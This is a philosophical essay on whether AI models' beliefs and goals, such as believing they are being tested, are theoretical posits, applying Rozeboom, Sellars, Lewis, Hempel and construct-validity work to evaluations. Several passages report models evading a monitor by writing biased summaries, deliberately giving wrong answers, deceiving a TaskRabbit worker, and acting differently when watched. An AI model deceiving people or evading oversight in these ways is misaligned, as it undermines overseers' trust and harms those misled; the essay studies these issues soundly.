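Nothing appears to settle which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, and Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, considers this the central difficulty for the idea that theories define their terms. For example, "A model that believes it is being tested takes fewer risks" might help to fix what evaluators mean by "believes", or it might be a discovery about models that have the belief. If it is part of the meaning, a model that took more risks could not count as a clear counterexample. Rozeboom's argument requires that some set of sentences fixes the meaning of a theoretical word, but it does not depend on which set.

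### The crisis

Rozeboom derived what he called a crisis from this account of meaning. If we replace a theoretical word with a nonsense word in all the sentences that give it its meaning, the sentences work just as well, because the original word brought no meaning of its own to them. It only had to be the same word each time, so we can replace it with a blank or a variable, as in a Ramsey sentence. This leaves a condition in purely observational words, and the theoretical word designates whatever satisfies it. Usually nothing in the condition ensures that only one thing does. If several things satisfy it, the word designates all of them, since nothing in its use favours one over the others.

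Rozeboom (1959), in *Studies in The Empiricist Theory of Scientific Meaning*, concluded that a theoretical term must be able to designate indefinitely many things at once. On Carnap's view, the freight rules only partly interpret "believed", because they leave 20 pairs of runs undecided and so fit about a million assignments of belief. On Rozeboom's view, if the word had no other source of meaning, it would stand for every one of those properties at once.

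This causes trouble for logic, which normally assumes that a name or a predicate stands for one thing. Rozeboom suggested that a sentence with several possible subjects or properties is presumably true if some combination of them makes it true. In one of the undecided pairs, some of the properties that "believed" designates apply and others do not. By this rule, "the model believed that it was being tested" and "the model did not believe that it was being tested" are both true. But no single property makes both true together, so the sentence that joins them with "and" is false, even though each is true on its own.

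Rozeboom did not welcome this result. The only alternative he saw was that theoretical words never refer to anything that observational words cannot. That would preserve ordinary logic, but scientists could then never use a theory to talk about things they had no means of talking about before. He considered this alternative a return to positivism, which he had already declared dead. He invited critics to show where his reasoning had gone wrong.

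Carnap had proposed another solution, using a device from logic that picks one thing that satisfies a condition without specifying which. Rozeboom (1964), in *Of Selection Operators and Semanticists*, objected that this amounted to abandoning the empiricism Carnap had championed for years. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, also rejected arbitrary choice. He argued that scientists can reasonably hope that only one set of things will fit a good theory. In his view, if more than one fits, the theory has failed and its terms name nothing. Rozeboom had allowed for this in a footnote, where he made an exception for any term that works like "the so-and-so" and designates nothing unless exactly one thing fits.

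Lewis's hope is more reasonable than the freight rules make it look, because he began with a richer vocabulary. His old terms, which need not report observations, include words like "because", and he held that words such as "bigger than" keep their usual meaning when people apply them to hidden things. A theory could then include the claims that a model's belief is an internal state, that the cues cause it, and that the payment stays on hold because of it. This would rule out most of the million assignments, since an arbitrary selection of runs need not correspond to any single internal state. But Lewis also noted that a stronger theory runs a greater risk of fitting nothing at all. If no internal state has those causes and effects, then "believes" in this sense refers to nothing in the model.

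The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later proposals. Gerhard Schurz restricts theoretical terms to natural kinds, which excludes arbitrary collections and makes it plausible again that only one interpretation fits. Holger Andreas accepts a range of interpretations and counts a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. On his approach, the laws of logic still hold, and the classification of the 20 undecided pairs is indeterminate. This seems the most accurate way to report the freight test as it stands, because the two rules give no reason to classify those pairs either way.

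Researchers can also narrow the range by adding assumptions. If Smolin and Wilder's scheme relied only on yes-or-no decisions, researchers could double the log-odds of every z, halve every βⱼ and adjust the assumed spread of z to match. This would leave the predictions the same but make the supposed degrees of belief quite different. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by assuming that the probabilities a model states are scattered around z itself. The assumption is sensible, and it makes z a degree of belief on the usual scale.

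Rozeboom's problem affects the subject of an attribution as well as the verb. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to one instance of it running on a particular text, or to a persona that the model adopts. In the freight test, one run may contain a remark about testing while the next does not. If "the model" can refer to either run, then "the model believes that it is being tested" and its denial can both be true. Testers can remove this ambiguity by naming the run. They may also need to specify the point in the chain of thought, because Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs, as they measure them, change meaningfully during deliberation.

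## The view that goals and beliefs are theoretical posits

Rozeboom's two conditions help decide whether a word is theoretical, but they do not explain why anyone would need theoretical words to talk about minds. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars offered a story as an explanation. He presented it in lectures at the University of London in 1956, according to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*.

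Sellars imagined a community whose members talk only about public things and what those things do. They can describe a neighbor's behavior, predict what she would do if it rained and explain what her sentences mean, but they have no words for thoughts. Sellars named them after Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who treated most talk about the mind as talk about what people do and tend to do.

These people have trouble explaining sensible behavior that is silent. Suppose a woman steps outside, looks at the sky and goes back for her coat. If she had said "It looks like rain, so I'll need a coat", her neighbors would understand why she turned back, but she said nothing. One neighbor, Jones, proposes the theory that something like the unspoken sentence occurred inside her and made her go back. He adds that when people do talk, their speech is the last stage of a process that began with an inner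 episode of the same kind. He calls these episodes thoughts.

Jones models thoughts on sentences, much as physicists modelled the molecules of a gas on tiny elastic balls. Like a sentence, a thought has a meaning, can be true or false and can follow from others, but Jones specifies that it makes no sound and needs no hidden tongue. His theory works even though he does not know what thoughts consist of. His neighbours later learn to report their own thoughts directly, but Jones had good grounds for using the word "thought" before anyone could do so.

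Testers are in Jones's position when a model holds the freight payment and its chain of thought contains no remark about testing. They have seen other runs in which the model made the remark and held the payment, and they may suppose that the same process occurred in this run without producing the remark. Jones could take most of what his neighbours said at face value, so their speech was a good model for their thoughts. The testers' theory is weaker in this respect because a language model may be playing a part, which makes its sentences a less reliable model for its thoughts.

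Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, called the story a myth, since nobody introduced words like "belief" and "pain" as terms in a scientific hypothesis. But he thought it might be a good myth, meaning that the words mean what they would have meant if the story were true. He had not tested this, but he offered as evidence that everyday generalisations about the mind sound almost like definitions. For example, it would be close to a contradiction to say that people in severe pain usually don't want it to stop. We would expect this if the generalisations gave the words their meaning.

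### How a theory can define its own terms

To show how a theory can give meaning to a new word, Lewis described a detective addressing the guests at a country house. The detective explains that X, Y and Z plotted the murder, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, and know only what part each of the three played. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The detective posited X, Y and Z to explain a body and some blood on the wallpaper, but the guests can see all three, so here, as with van Fraassen's X-ray tube, a theoretical word names an observable thing.

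We can do the same for the freight test with a theory of three lines:

1. Made-up names and round amounts cause the model to believe that it is being tested.
2. The file about deployment causes the model to have the goal of passing.
3. The belief and the goal together cause the model to hold the payment.

In the theory's Ramsey sentence, a variable x takes the place of the belief and a variable y the place of the goal. Let N stand for the odd names and amounts, F for the file and H for the held payment:

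*There are states x and y such that N causes x, F causes y, and x and y together cause H.*

After replacing the mental words with variables, Lewis defines those words from what remains. "The belief that it is being tested" names the state in the place of x, and "the goal of passing" names the state in the place of y, provided that exactly one pair of states fits. Each definition mentions the role of the other state, but this is not circular, because variables have replaced both words. This helps with a difficulty about the sixth report, where the evidence for a wish depended on an assumption about a belief and vice versa. On Lewis's method, testers introduce and judge the belief and the goal together.

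These definitions don't make "belief" an observation term. They use "causes" and "there are states", which Carnap's basic observation language excludes, and testers still have to infer that some states fill the two roles. But if researchers ever identified a state that filled the role of x, calling it the belief would not be a matter of taste. According to Lewis, the identity would follow from the definition and the discovery, just as the guests had no choice about who X was.

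Writing the theory out also shows which runs the testers still need, because the third line is about a combination and they removed all the cues together. If that line is right, the payment should stay on hold in about 21 runs out of 50 with only the odd names or only the file, and in 46 with both. If odd names alone produce 46, the supposed goal isn't needed to explain the result, and the model may just be more likely to hold payments to suppliers with strange names.

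Three lines are far too few to capture what anyone means by "belief". Suppose that round numbers trip one switch in a program, the word "deployed" trips another, and the two together block payments. The program fits the Ramsey sentence, but nobody would say it has a belief. Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do, as long as everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. For a belief about testing, these might include that it weakens when good evidence turns up that the suppliers are real, and that it makes threats inside the scenario less frightening, but neither is true of the program's two switches.

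Lewis allowed some of the platitudes to be false. He suggested joining them in a cluster that is true if most of them are, so with three platitudes, any two are enough. Similarly, if the detective gets one time wrong by twenty minutes, X is still Plum. But if nothing comes close to filling the roles, none of the mental words refers to anything, because the theory introduced them together. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that language models have beliefs but not goals. They could delete the platitudes about goals, but then the theory would no longer explain why a belief about testing leads to a held payment.

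### What a posit buys

Psychologists who studied animals used posits of this kind for decades. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* (Verplanck and Hayes, 1953) reported that learning theorists largely agreed on how to define a drive such as hunger. They treated it as an intervening variable, a quantity that links what experimenters do to an animal with what the animal does next. Experimenters produce hunger by withholding food for a stated number of hours, and they measure it by running, bar pressing, eating and other behavior that varies with the time since the animal was fed.

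The American psychologist Neal Miller showed that a variable such as thirst can reduce the number of links needed to connect experimental conditions to behavior. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The rat may then drink more, press a bar faster to get water, or tolerate more of the bitter substance quinine in its water. Connecting each condition directly to each response takes nine links. If all three conditions affect thirst and thirst affects all three responses, six are enough. With ten conditions and ten responses, the number falls from a hundred to twenty, but with two of each, it is four either way.

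The smaller number of links also makes the theory easier to refute. In the simplest version, each condition i produces an amount of thirst aᵢ, each response j has a sensitivity bⱼ, and

effect of condition i on response j = aᵢ × bⱼ.

Six numbers then have to account for nine measurements, and only five of the six are free, because doubling every a and halving every b changes none of the predictions. The measurements could therefore contradict the theory in four independent ways. In the freight test, suppose that odd names raise the share of held payments by 40 percentage points and the share of "yes" answers to a later question about testing by 20 points. If a plain statement that this is an evaluation raises held payments by 30 points, it should then raise "yes" answers by 15 points, whereas separate links would allow any change.

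Real results can fail such a check. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, detection of evaluations when asked rose, while unprompted mentions of them fell. A single variable that raises both responses in the same way in both models cannot produce this pattern. Explaining it requires at least a second variable, perhaps a tendency to mention what the model has noticed, or a different relationship between the variable and the responses in each model.

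Counting links can be misleading, as a debate about whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to one another showed. One side argued that this single ability unifies many behaviors that would otherwise each need a rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk answered that anyone who credits chimpanzees with the ability must also credit them with rules for reading behavior. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's analysis, on which Povinelli and Vonk's hypothesis therefore snips out an intervening variable. The same reply can be made about language models. A model has to register the odd names before it can form any belief about testing, so a theory that includes the belief also includes a detector for names. The belief is worth adding to the theory only if it connects several cues with several responses that then change together.

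Testers can look for such a connection without changing the cues. The payment stayed on hold in 21 of the 50 runs that had no cues. Suppose the chain of thought mentioned a test in 10 of those 50 runs. If the remark and the payment had separate causes, we would expect the payment to stay on hold in about 4 of the 10. If it stayed on hold in 9, something that varied from run to run must have linked them. That might be a belief, or it might be the remark itself, since the model computes the rest of its output from text that includes the word "test". The testers could check by deleting the remark and letting the model continue from there.

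### Whether science could do without posits

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Carl Hempel raised a doubt about the value of all theoretical terms. He began from the idea that science looks for regularities that let people predict and explain events. If theoretical terms help with this, they must connect some observable facts with others, and scientists could state those connections directly and drop the terms. If the terms don't help, scientists have no reason to keep them. Either way, the terms are unnecessary. Miller's nine links seem to illustrate the point, since they cover everything that the six links through thirst do.

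An obvious reason to keep theoretical terms is that science would become impossibly complicated without them. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) points out that this defends only their usefulness. Theoretical terms could be indispensable in practice and still tell us nothing about the world beyond the observable facts. Theories would then be instruments for inferring one observation from another.

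Hempel's answer was that scientists use theories to reason inductively as well as deductively. Take a theory that contains only these three claims:

- A model that believes that it is being tested remarks on it.
- A model that believes that it is being tested holds risky payments.
- A model that believes that it is being tested answers "yes" when somebody asks.

The three claims don't logically entail anything about remarks, payments or answers, because they would all be true if no model ever had the belief. But a tester who sees a remark and a held payment can infer that the belief is probably present and predict a "yes". If she discards the belief and keeps only the theory's observable consequences, she has no basis for that prediction. A critic can reply that "models that remark and hold the payment usually answer yes" states the connection without the belief, and philosophers argued for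 years about whether replies of this sort succeed. Once somebody has asked enough models, their answers can support the critic's sentence. Before that, the only reason to accept it is the theory about belief, so the posit supports a prediction that the list of links can't support alone.

*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2025) compares two ways of removing theoretical terms from a theory. One keeps every consequence that contains only observation terms, and the other keeps the Ramsey sentence. The results can differ. Suppose the observable facts are the order of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the theory adds that some numbers have a property A but no number is the smallest with A. Every consequence of the theory that can be stated in the usual formal language for the order, which cannot talk about properties in general, is true of the whole numbers. But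 no property could play the part of A, because every non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. The Ramsey sentence captures the theory's requirement that such a property exist, while the list of consequences misses it.

Lewis replied to the idea that theories are only instruments by arguing that a theory can do without a word and still need the thing the word names. His definitions let anyone replace "belief" throughout a theory with a description of a state that has the causes and effects the theory gives for belief, but the theory is still true only if such a state exists.

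Hempel later lost confidence in the division of vocabulary that his dilemma assumed. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes a lecture in which Hempel called that picture of theories "not strictly untenable" but "misleading in several respects". The dilemma needs a vocabulary in which we can state all the direct links without using the disputed terms. For language models, that vocabulary would have to exclude the strong sense of "wrote that" as well as "believes".

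Research on the abilities of language models provides a more practical test of whether posits are worth having. Developers publish a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared three ways of explaining such scores by a few hidden capabilities. The method social scientists use for human test scores produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be little more than a stand-in for the model's size. Developers often publish that size, so Hempel's worry was justified for this factor.

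In Kearns's own method, a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This explained the scores more simply than the social scientists' method. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark more accurately than the computer scientists' method, which was based on the relation between size and performance. The improvement came from separating the hidden capabilities from what anyone could look up, which is good evidence that at least some posits about language models do more than relabel the data.

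### Constructs and how to validate them

Psychologists call a quantity they infer from test results a construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawlike relations that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers check whether its scores relate to other scores as the network implies. Cronbach and Meehl drew on logical empiricism, which had a similar picture of theories.

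In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should adopt this account for language models. His example is reasoning. The leading theory of human abilities arranges them in three levels, from narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, through broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, to a general factor at the top. A reasoning score combines scores on several narrow tasks. Across models, it should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

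Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which conflicts with the network. Either the tests or the network might be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because people who build benchmarks have only recently begun to check them carefully. He also accepts that a network built for humans may need revision for machines, although revising it changes what "reasoning" means. His position is reasonable as long as researchers decide beforehand which results would make them revise the network. Otherwise they can blame every failure on a benchmark, and no result could count against the claim that a model reasons.

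Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted the focus from the construct to how people use a score. They held that researchers have to show that the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. For example, a tester might have to justify inferring from a high score that a model is ready to prepare tax forms. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what the test measures, and he notes that Kane thought theoretical constructs typically need a network.

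Denny Borsboom gives the most demanding account, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than merely behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or a particular landmark. Borsboom's followers could conclude that nobody should speak of measuring a model's capabilities, but Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive when such language helps people predict what models will do.

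Borsboom objects that networks supply a meaning without picking out a real thing. He argues that hardly any psychological term has a network rich enough to identify it uniquely, and that correlations between scores, however large, are not enough. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give one language model far more tests than any human volunteer would tolerate, so networks for models can be much richer. He adds that a causal structure behind the scores should produce correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for such a structure. Even without one, agreement gives some justification for using the psychological word.

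These answers work better for capabilities than for goals. If a reasoning score predicts how well a model will do on similar problems, users may not care what produces the score. But people attribute goals partly to anticipate how a model will act in untested situations, perhaps when it has more power or less supervision. A correlation across existing tests gives little reason to expect the same behavior in those situations, unless something in the model persists and produces it. Lewis's definitions also require a state with the right causes and effects, which puts him closer to Borsboom than to Freiesleben on this point. This requirement is the right one for a claim like "the model wants to be deployed", although it is harder to meet.

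A model's belief that it is being tested raises another difficulty, because the belief may come and go within a single run. Capabilities such as reasoning and working memory stay roughly the same from one test to the next, so researchers can compare them across many models. For the belief, the useful comparisons are between runs and between sets of cues.

### Labelling deception

Treating goals and beliefs as theoretical posits has practical consequences for people who want to detect deception automatically. To test a detector, they need examples that they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples that matter most. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about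 some outcome. A log can show that a statement was false, but not what the system believed, what it was trying to make the reader believe, or why.

They borrow a classification of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and can't stop. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play may be repeating what worked before, with no idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects it to influence her opponent's beliefs, and would play differently if she thought the opponent knew her cards. Only the poker player's kind of deception is strategic. An experimenter could test whether the dog is more like her by seeing if it still whines when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, that suggests a habit.

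One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. The summaries would look the same in either case, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect it was a reflex because the training was so narrow.

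In another example, a user tells a model that the right answer to a question about viruses will help to make a biological weapon, and asks it to reply with a single letter. Google's model Gemma gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so deliberately to hinder the user. If the test had recorded only the letter, the answer would have looked like a deliberate lie. The explanation makes it look more like a clumsy refusal, since someone trying to mislead the user probably wouldn't say so. Gemma may also have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to stop itself from adding the explanation.

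They explain why labels are so uncertain using what they call the intentional triad of desires, beliefs and actions. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so when a cat waits beside a hole in the skirting board, we infer that it believes there is a mouse inside. With language models, researchers are unsure what desires there are, if any, and the beliefs can change with the prompt, which leaves only the actions. When a model only converses, even its actions are hard to use as evidence, because they are the same as its statements and nobody can catch it doing one thing while saying another.

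Smith, Chughtai and Nanda count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does, and they do not require the belief to be a hidden state. But their argument about labels applies at least as strongly if beliefs are posits. A score of 95% for a deception detector would mean that it agreed with the labels 95% of the time, and each label would rest on somebody's theory of what the model believed and wanted.

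### One action and two explanations

Suppose a model is freeing space on a nearly full disk. The quickest way to finish would be to delete a large file that belongs to the user, but the model leaves it alone. The model may believe that somebody is watching and want approval, or it may believe that nobody is watching and want to protect the file. Each explanation combines a belief with a goal, and both predict what happened. Repeating the scenario would not show which is right, because both predict the same result every time.

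Testers can distinguish a model that wants approval from one that wants to protect a file by changing whether the model has reason to believe it is being watched. In half the runs, they tell the model that a supervisor reviews every action. In the other half, they tell it that logging is off and nobody will find out which files it deleted. A model that wants approval should delete the file more often when told that logging is off, and a model that wants to protect the file should leave it alone in both cases.

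If deletions rise when logging is off, that is strong evidence against the protective goal. If they do not rise, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that wanted approval might not have believed the message about logging. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the supervisor and changing what the supervisor likes. The testers leave a note in the folder saying that reviewers mark assistants down for leaving large files behind. They have to word it as information, because a model that simply follows instructions would also delete the file if told to.

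| Situation | Believes somebody is watching and wants approval | Believes nobody is watching and wants to protect the file |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | leaves the file | leaves the file |
| Logging is off | deletes it, if it believes the message | leaves the file |
| Reviewers dislike large files | deletes it | leaves the file |

A trained habit of never deleting a file that the instructions don't mention would produce the same results as the protective goal in all three situations. To distinguish the two, testers could schedule an automatic clean-up that will delete the file within the hour, and allow the model to copy it. A model with the protective goal would then have a reason to copy the file, but a model with only the habit would not.

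Even after many experiments, several descriptions of the belief may fit equally well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says she left her keycard at home. She may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, and they doubt that there is always a further fact about which she believes. Similarly, a model that leaves the file alone when a supervisor is present might believe that a person is watching, that a program is keeping a record, or that somebody may check later. Testers can tell these beliefs apart if the model acts differently when they remove the person, the record or the later check. If it acts the same whichever one they remove, they have no grounds for choosing a more specific description.

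## The view that mental states can be observed directly

People seldom feel that they are applying a theory to one another, even though Jones's neighbours needed one before they could talk about thoughts. When a friend at dinner leans across the table with his eyes on the salt, the others see that he wants it, without first noting the angle of his arm and working out what he is probably after. Defenders of direct social perception think that the others really do see this rather than infer it. Smortchkova, in *Seeing emotions without mindreading them*, summarises their view as the claim that we can perceive other people's emotions, and that by perceiving them we come to understand and ascribe them.

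The view competes with two others. According to "theory theory", people understand one another by using a theory, much as Jones did. According to "simulation theory", they imagine being in the other person's position and attribute to that person whatever they themselves think or feel there. *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (Gallagher, 2008) points out that both require more than perception, and argues that we can grasp another person's intentions and feelings by perceiving them.

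The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we describe a face as sad, radiant or bored even when we can't describe its features in any other way. If we inferred the sadness from the features, we would presumably need some description of them to infer it from. The inference may be so quick and habitual that nobody notices making it. But the visual system also processes a lot of information, without our noticing, before we see a table, and we don't conclude from this that tables are theoretical.

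### How a feeling could be visible

Those who deny that we see anger usually argue that it is inside the head. Krueger's *Direct Social Perception* discusses a reply from Joel Smith, who compares a person's misery to the back of an apple. We see only the front, but we experience a whole apple because we expect to see the rest if we walk round it. Similarly, we see only a frown but experience the misery along with it, and what the person does next usually fits. Krueger thinks this concedes too much, because on Smith's account we still see only the frown.

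Krueger himself proposes that the expression is part of the emotion. His evidence comes from people with limited facial expression. People with Moebius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth, often describe a muted emotional life, and one man reported that he would "sort of think happy or think sad" without really feeling it. Researchers have found a similar effect in people whose faces Botox had partly immobilised. A man with Bell's palsy, a temporary facial paralysis, described an emotional limbo that lifted over several months as his face recovered. Krueger argues that if taking away the expression takes away some of the emotion, the expression was part of it. But the expression might instead be one of the emotion's causes, since removing a cause can also weaken its effect.

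Pierre Jacob objects that if the scowl is the anger, then the proposal is behaviorism, the view that mental states are nothing but behavior. If the scowl isn't the anger, he argues, then all we see is a scowl. Krueger answers that the scowl is part of the anger, as the tip is part of an iceberg. But W.E.S. McNeill points out that people can see some trees without seeing the forest, so seeing a part may not be enough. Krueger replies that it depends on the part. A visitor who has toured the main buildings of the University of Exeter has seen the university, but one who has seen only a pebble from the campus has not.

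This view doesn't cover every mental state. Krueger's examples are a partner's sadness, a niece's joy and a friend's desire for a beer as he reaches into the fridge. He accepts that ulterior motives and irony often call for other methods. In the freight test, the supposed wish to pass so as to be deployed looks much more like an ulterior motive than like the friend's desire for a beer.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske defended a more modest claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, he agreed that nobody can see another person's anger, but thought that we can see *that* the person is angry, just as we can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. On his account, Sally sees that Tom is angry only if, in the circumstances, Tom would not look angry to her unless he was. Tom's wife may meet this condition when a stranger does not.

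Dretske's version is more useful for language models, because a tester could meet his condition even if a model's belief were a hidden state.

### How a theoretical word becomes a word for reporting

In the second half of Sellars's story, the word "thought" acquires this sort of use. Once the neighbours have learned Jones's theory, Tom can conclude from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking about rain. Dick can also apply the theory to himself, using the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick, applauding when he says "I am thinking about rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowning when his behaviour doesn't. In time Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without checking his behaviour.

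Jones introduced the word to explain behavior, and behavior still counts as evidence for applying it. But Dick now also uses it to report his thoughts without inferring them from anything. Learning to do this changed how he finds out about his thoughts, but not what kind of thing they are. So the fact that a state was first posited as part of a theory doesn't show that it can never be observed.

The same training could work for other people's states. A new nurse might use a checklist to decide whether a patient who can't speak is in pain. Over the years, some patients recover and tell her she was wrong. She learns from these corrections and eventually sees pain at a glance.

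Such a judgement counts as an observation only if it reliably tracks the state. The nurse should usually judge that the patient is in pain when he is, and seldom when he isn't. Untaught judgements, such as a child's impression that her mother is cross, have to meet the same standard. Sellars thought that a person who says "this is green" reports an observation only if she also knows that her saying so is a reliable sign of something green. Otherwise her report shows no more knowledge than a thermometer's reading. Dretske required only reliability. Sellars's requirement seems better for a science, where colleagues need some reason to accept a report that comes without an argument.

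A judgement that tracks a mental state in one setting may not track it in another. Tom's wife is never wrong about his mood at home. But if he plays a furious king on stage, he will scowl at every performance whatever his mood, so she can't tell from the scowl whether he is angry.

### Whether judgements about language models track anything

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest case for observing minds in language models. In *Going Whole Hog*, they hold that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start with plain, high-level descriptions of what such a system does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue from these that it has a mind. They think it is a mistake to start with the details of the computation or with a ready-made theory of mind.

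This order is sensible, since people don't study neurons before deciding that a neighbour has beliefs. But "answers" is ambiguous in the same way as "wrote". Sceptics will accept that ChatGPT answers questions in the weak sense in which a ticket machine answers a question about the fare. If Cappelen and Dever need the strong sense, they have already assumed much of their conclusion.

Krueger's idea that mental states have visible parts provides another way to argue that a model's mental states can be observed directly. People count on their fingers and do long division on paper, and the marks on the paper help to produce the result. A chain of thought is similar to those marks because it feeds into the model's later output. A tester who reads "this may be a test" may therefore be looking at part of the process that led to the held payment. Deleting the remark to see whether the payment stays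 on hold is similar to asking what happens to an emotion when a person's face can't move.

Even if the payment then went out, that would not show that the model had the belief. A novelist may write in her notes that the butler suspects a trap. Removing the note would change the next chapter, but the novelist herself doesn't suspect a trap.

The main reason to doubt this view is that models learn from the writing of people who usually had the beliefs and feelings their words suggest. A model can therefore produce the words that would go with a belief, and might do so whether or not it has the belief. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that this breaks a link between language and thought that people have long relied on. René Descartes held that using words aptly in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward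 sign of thought, and until recently no machine came close to testing this. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with the faces people see in clouds.

Freire and colleagues add that some attributions to machines may still be correct. Training on human writing might even produce such states, since a system that keeps track of what a suspicious clerk suspects will be better at predicting what he writes next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviewed the evidence from behavior and from models' internal mechanisms, and concluded that models do more than memorise and repeat common patterns. This rules out the crudest explanation of fluent text, but a system could keep track of a suspicion without having it, as a novelist does with a character's suspicions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière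 and Buckner, 2026) describes a continuing debate between people who credit the models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching.

We would begin to doubt that a friend was angry if he said he was furious and then cheerfully passed the salt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar mismatches in AI models. Models have passed false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person is mistaken, but small changes to a test can make them fail. When models act as agents, what they write is also sometimes inconsistent with what they do. Relying on a model's unprompted remarks may also miss a great deal, since Claude Opus 4.6 seldom mentioned evaluations on its own but often identified them when asked.

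The impression also depends on how much of the record an observer has seen. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) recounts a report by the testing organisation METR that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a puzzle designed to keep software out. Someone who hears only this will find it hard not to see a lie. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, objected that people had guided the model with a lot of prompting, and that it was unclear whether the model could have the beliefs that lying requires.

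Observers probably do better with short-range goals. Suppose a model can't open a file, looks for a backup, finds it locked and asks the user for the password. Saying "it is trying to get into the file" is close to saying "he wants the salt". The description goes only a little beyond what the model did, and observers can soon check it against the model's next few steps. Experienced testers probably rarely disagree about cases like this or get them wrong.

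Nobody has shown that testers' immediate judgements are as good when they concern a belief about testing or a wish to be deployed, and it would be hard to show. The nurse had patients who could tell her when she was wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's point about deception detectors also applies to testers, who can learn whether their judgements are right only from examples in which somebody already knows what the model believed.

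### The argument from overattribution

Some critics argue that people are such poor judges of minds that a machine's behavior should not count as evidence that it has one. People certainly attribute minds easily. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, the viewers described chases, fights and escapes. It may be wrong to assume that the viewers didn't mean this literally, because Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that attributing a mental state is as distinct from believing that it is real as researchers who study robots have supposed.

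The standard example from computing is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a therapist by responding to superficial features of what people typed, and some users became attached to it even though they knew it was a program. Researchers call the tendency to read too much understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect.

Three later criticisms, all of which Rushing quotes at length, drew on the same worry. They were about older systems than today's:

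- In 2018 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, discussed a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Admirers said it had realised that it should dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that it had no idea what a wall was, because programs of this kind did badly when somebody changed the game slightly.
- In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them. It gets by in small talk. It fails when the other person needs help with something new, such as a catapult for coconuts or an angry bear, because it has never connected the words with things.
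- In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and argued that readers supply the meaning they think they find in the text.

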